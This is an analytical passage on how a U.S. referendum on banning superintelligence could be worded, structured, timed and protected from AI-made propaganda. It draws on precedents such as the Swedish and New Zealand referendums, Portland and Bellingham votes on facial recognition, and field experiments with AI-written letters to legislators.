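The verb in a ballot question could change the result. Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that people are less willing to "forbid" something than to say that the law should not "allow" it. Voters asked whether to forbid superintelligence could therefore answer more permissively than voters asked whether to allow it, although the two questions would have the same practical meaning. The definition matters too. If the ballot used the phrase "match or exceed" from the Sanders-Casar summary, voters would be deciding whether to ban a much larger set of systems.

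Congress could give the wording of a ballot question on superintelligence to an independent body that tests it on voters. Before the 2016 referendum, Britain's Electoral Commission found that asking only whether the country should "remain" in the European Union might favor that side, and Parliament added "or leave". A similar American body could test whether voters understood that the question concerned future systems rather than the chatbots they already use.

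### The trouble with a single yes or no

A single referendum question can also misrepresent what people want. If the only people who voted for a permanent ban were the 30 percent who said in a Bryson Gillette survey that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, the ban would lose by 70 to 30. A senator could then claim that the public had approved superintelligence, although 64 percent in the same survey did not want anyone to build it yet. A ban that lasted until people could control the technology might pass easily on the same day.

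Giving voters more options on a single question doesn't always settle it. In 1980 Sweden held an advisory referendum on nuclear power with three options, all of which would eventually phase it out. The options got 18.9, 39.1 and 38.7 percent of the vote, so none had a majority. Parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor but later abandoned the plan, and Sweden still has six reactors in operation.

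A better ballot would separate the decisions and let everyone answer all of them:

1. Should federal law forbid anyone to build superintelligence now?
2. If the law forbids it, when should Congress be able to lift the ban: never, only after an independent body finds that people can control the technology, or whenever Congress thinks best?
3. If the law allows it, should developers have to meet mandatory safety standards?

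New Zealand used a similar design in 1992, when it asked voters whether to change the electoral system and, separately, which new system they would prefer if it changed. People who opposed any change could still answer the second question. Voters could rank the three answers about lifting a ban on superintelligence, and the rankings would show which answer most people could accept. An overwhelming majority would probably say yes to the question about standards, but including it would prevent politicians from counting people who want strict rules as people who want no rules.

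The ballot would still leave out the question of how much risk people accept, because few voters could make a considered choice between a 2 percent risk and a 0.2 percent risk in a polling booth.

### When to hold it

People voting too early would be judging a technology they could hardly picture, and might change their minds after an accident or a cure. If the vote came too late, a company might already have built the system. Waiting for the November 2028 general election would raise turnout, but building the system would stay legal for almost two years. Congress could instead forbid the work until the result was in, so that voters still had a real choice.

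The Roosevelt administration objected that the referendum in Ludlow's amendment would waste time in an emergency. Edouard Izac, a California congressman, replied that raising an army and finding ships for it would take so long that a short delay for voting wouldn't matter. The same reply works for superintelligence if companies still need years to build it and no rival is close, but not if a rival is months away. In that case, the government would probably not want to publish what it knew.

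### Whether legislators could ignore the result

In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. The referendum was advisory, so parliament could legally go against the result, and in 1963 it voted to switch to the right. Drivers switched in 1967. In the eight years between the two votes, traffic between Sweden and its neighbors, which drove on the right, had strengthened the case for switching.

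Frazier argued in an earlier article, *Put AI on the ballot*, that the result would let voters see whether representatives listen to them. This would work best if officials published the count for each congressional district. Delegates would then have reliable local instruction, which national polls can't give. Trustees and their opponents at the next election would know exactly how many constituents the trustees were overruling.

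Legislators who dislike the result will look for reasons to discount it, such as low turnout, a narrow margin or a misleading question. Experiments suggest that many citizens would consider some of those reasons fair. Legislators could prevent the worst arguments by saying before the vote what turnout and majority they would respect. A promise made afterwards would be much less credible, because they would already know which threshold produced the answer they preferred.

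### AI-generated personas in a referendum campaign

A campaign about superintelligence would be an obvious target for AI-made propaganda. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system drafts a popular initiative to deport undocumented migrants and organizes the signature drive. It also fills thousands of online forums with fake mothers, fake retired soldiers and fake factory workers, who argue in convincing local dialects and seem to outnumber everyone else. A faked recording of a political leader spreads before anyone can disprove it, and the measure passes with 58 percent of the vote.

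Altman invented this scenario, so it is not evidence that personas can win a referendum. The article's real examples are weaker. A faked recording circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election, but nobody has shown that it changed the result. Altman also says the Brexit referendum and Chile's 2022 vote on a new constitution had similar dynamics, but both took place before ChatGPT was released.

Experiments give better reason for concern. In 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues reported that conversations with an AI model changed people's candidate preferences more than political video ads usually do. The conversations also had large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The participants, however, had agreed to talk to a chatbot for a study. In a real campaign, many voters would ignore a stranger's messages, and the other side would send its own.

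Personas might do more harm by misleading people about what others think. A voter who sees hundreds of apparent neighbors calling a ban hopeless may decide that voting for one is pointless. Opponents of a ban would also have better tools, because the companies with the most to lose from one have the most capable models. Many voters would ask those companies' chatbots to explain the ballot question, and even a slight, unintended bias in the answers could matter in a vote as close as Austria's, where half a percent of the voters could have reversed the result.

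Altman recommends labels on AI-generated political content, heavy penalties for fake grassroots campaigns, independent audits of the AI systems that campaigns use, and a legally required debate period after an initiative qualifies for the ballot and before the vote. Labels are the weakest of these because, as Altman concedes, people can remove them. A debate period would give journalists time to expose fakes, but also give propagandists longer to work. Penalties would deter an American company more than a foreign government.

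### Whether legislators are safer

Legislators have staff who can check claims, and they can meet the people who want to influence them, but they still face the same pressure, especially if they try to act as delegates. In a field experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters on policy issues to more than 7,000 state legislators, some written by people and some by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The legislators answered the GPT-3 letters almost as often as the human ones. A legislator who judges public opinion from the mail could therefore act on letters that no constituent wrote.

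That kind of deception doesn't require advanced AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to federal regulators in 2017 about rules for internet providers were fake. The campaigns behind the fake comments also sent Congress about half a million fake letters.

Trustees pay less attention to constituents' mail, so letters from invented constituents would affect them less. They would be more vulnerable to forged test results, fake experts, and real lobbyists who use AI to find the argument most likely to persuade each member. A campaign also has far fewer people to persuade in a legislature than in a referendum. To change Austria's result, it would have had to win over 15,000 voters, whose ballots were secret. Eleven members would have been enough to change the Ludlow vote, and the campaign could have checked the roll call to see how each had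 voted.

Neither referendums nor legislative votes are clearly safer, because referendums are more exposed to mass deception and legislatures are more exposed to pressure on a few identifiable people. Legislators could protect themselves fairly cheaply by confirming that letters come from real constituents and by using polls that recruit from address lists rather than polls of online volunteers. Verifying who is speaking is much harder in a national campaign, where people have a right to argue anonymously.

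### Popular votes on AI so far

Voters have made a few binding decisions about particular uses of AI and similar software. In November 2020, voters in Portland, Maine, banned the city government from using facial recognition. Voters in Bellingham, Washington, did the same a year later and also banned predictive policing. In a 2020 statewide referendum, about 56 percent of California voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with computerized assessments of the risk of releasing a defendant.

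The California result is hard to interpret. The bail industry, which would have lost its business, paid for the campaign to overturn the law. Some civil rights groups also opposed the law because they thought the assessments would be biased. The no votes therefore came both from people who wanted to keep cash bail and from people who wanted to abolish it without relying on an algorithm.

Voters appear never to have decided in a binding vote whether anyone may build advanced AI, let alone superintelligence. The votes in Portland and Bellingham concerned tools that each city could stop using the next day. A local vote against a data center would come closer to such a decision, but it would be partly about land, water and electricity, and the developer could build somewhere else.
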